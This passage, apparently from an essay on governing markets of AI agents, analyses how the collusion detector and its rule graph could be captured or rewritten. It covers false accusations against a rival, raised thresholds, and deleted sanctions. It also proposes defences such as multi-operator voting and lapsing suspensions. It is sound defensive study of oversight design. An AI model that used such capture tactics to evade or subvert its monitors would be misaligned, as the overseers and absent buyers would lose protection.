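Permanent exclusion can harm honest firms and buyers. If the detector wrongly accused an honest firm in 2% of rounds, that firm would have a 64% chance of being excluded within 50 rounds. Suspending one of only two firms creates a monopoly. In the experiment's market, the remaining firm could earn $3,025 a round by charging $72.50 for one product and $77.50 for the other, so buyers would suffer the harm that the rules are supposed to prevent. Exclusion therefore suits markets with many firms, though even there it comes too late if the first violation is ruinous.

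### Who controls the detector

All these calculations assume that no one manipulates the detector. A firm that controlled it could ensure that it was never fined itself and accuse its rival of collusion. Having the rival suspended for five rounds would earn it about $7,900 more than competing (5 × ($3,025 − $1,444)). A malicious controller that owned neither firm could suspend both and close the market. Stronger sanctions therefore make the institution safer against a malicious firm but more dangerous if someone captures the detector.

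The published rules offer some protection because the Oracle applies fixed formulas to public figures, so anyone with the figures can repeat the calculation and show that an accusation is false. But this works only if other people hold their own copy of the figures, unlike in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' study, where the dishonest host kept the only log. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) notes that software can verify that an approved source signed a report, but not that the report is true. Even proof that an accusation is false doesn't stop the suspension unless someone has the power to overrule the Controller.

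One remedy is to have four independent operators run the detector and impose a penalty only if three agree. By the Byzantine bound, this tolerates one malicious operator. All four would still miss the quiet cartel, because the formula they share does not detect it.

Control of the graph matters even more, because someone who can rewrite it could raise the thresholds until no case ever opens, or delete the move from Warning to Fined. The log would record the change but not prevent it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave the separation of powers and safe procedures for changing the rules to later research.

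*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* suggests a way to decide which rules should be hard to change. A rule should be hard to change if the worst harm from letting the parties present amend it, which often falls on people who are absent, exceeds the worst harm from being stuck with it. By that test, the operators could adjust fine rates fairly freely within set bounds. Who runs the detector and how long a suspension can last would need to be much harder to change, because buyers have no vote and would be harmed by any abuse.

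Someone still has to choose the people who guard those rules, a circularity that *Governance by Design* acknowledges. Törnberg proposes that authority should depend on a public record of past decisions instead of belonging permanently to one operator. That would help against a careless or biased operator, but a malicious one could behave well until a single false suspension was worth making. Limiting what a suspension can do is safer. If it lapsed after one round unless an independent body confirmed it, the firm controlling the detector would gain about $1,600 instead of $7,900. The drawback is that a malicious firm would also return after one round if the independent body had not yet confirmed its suspension.
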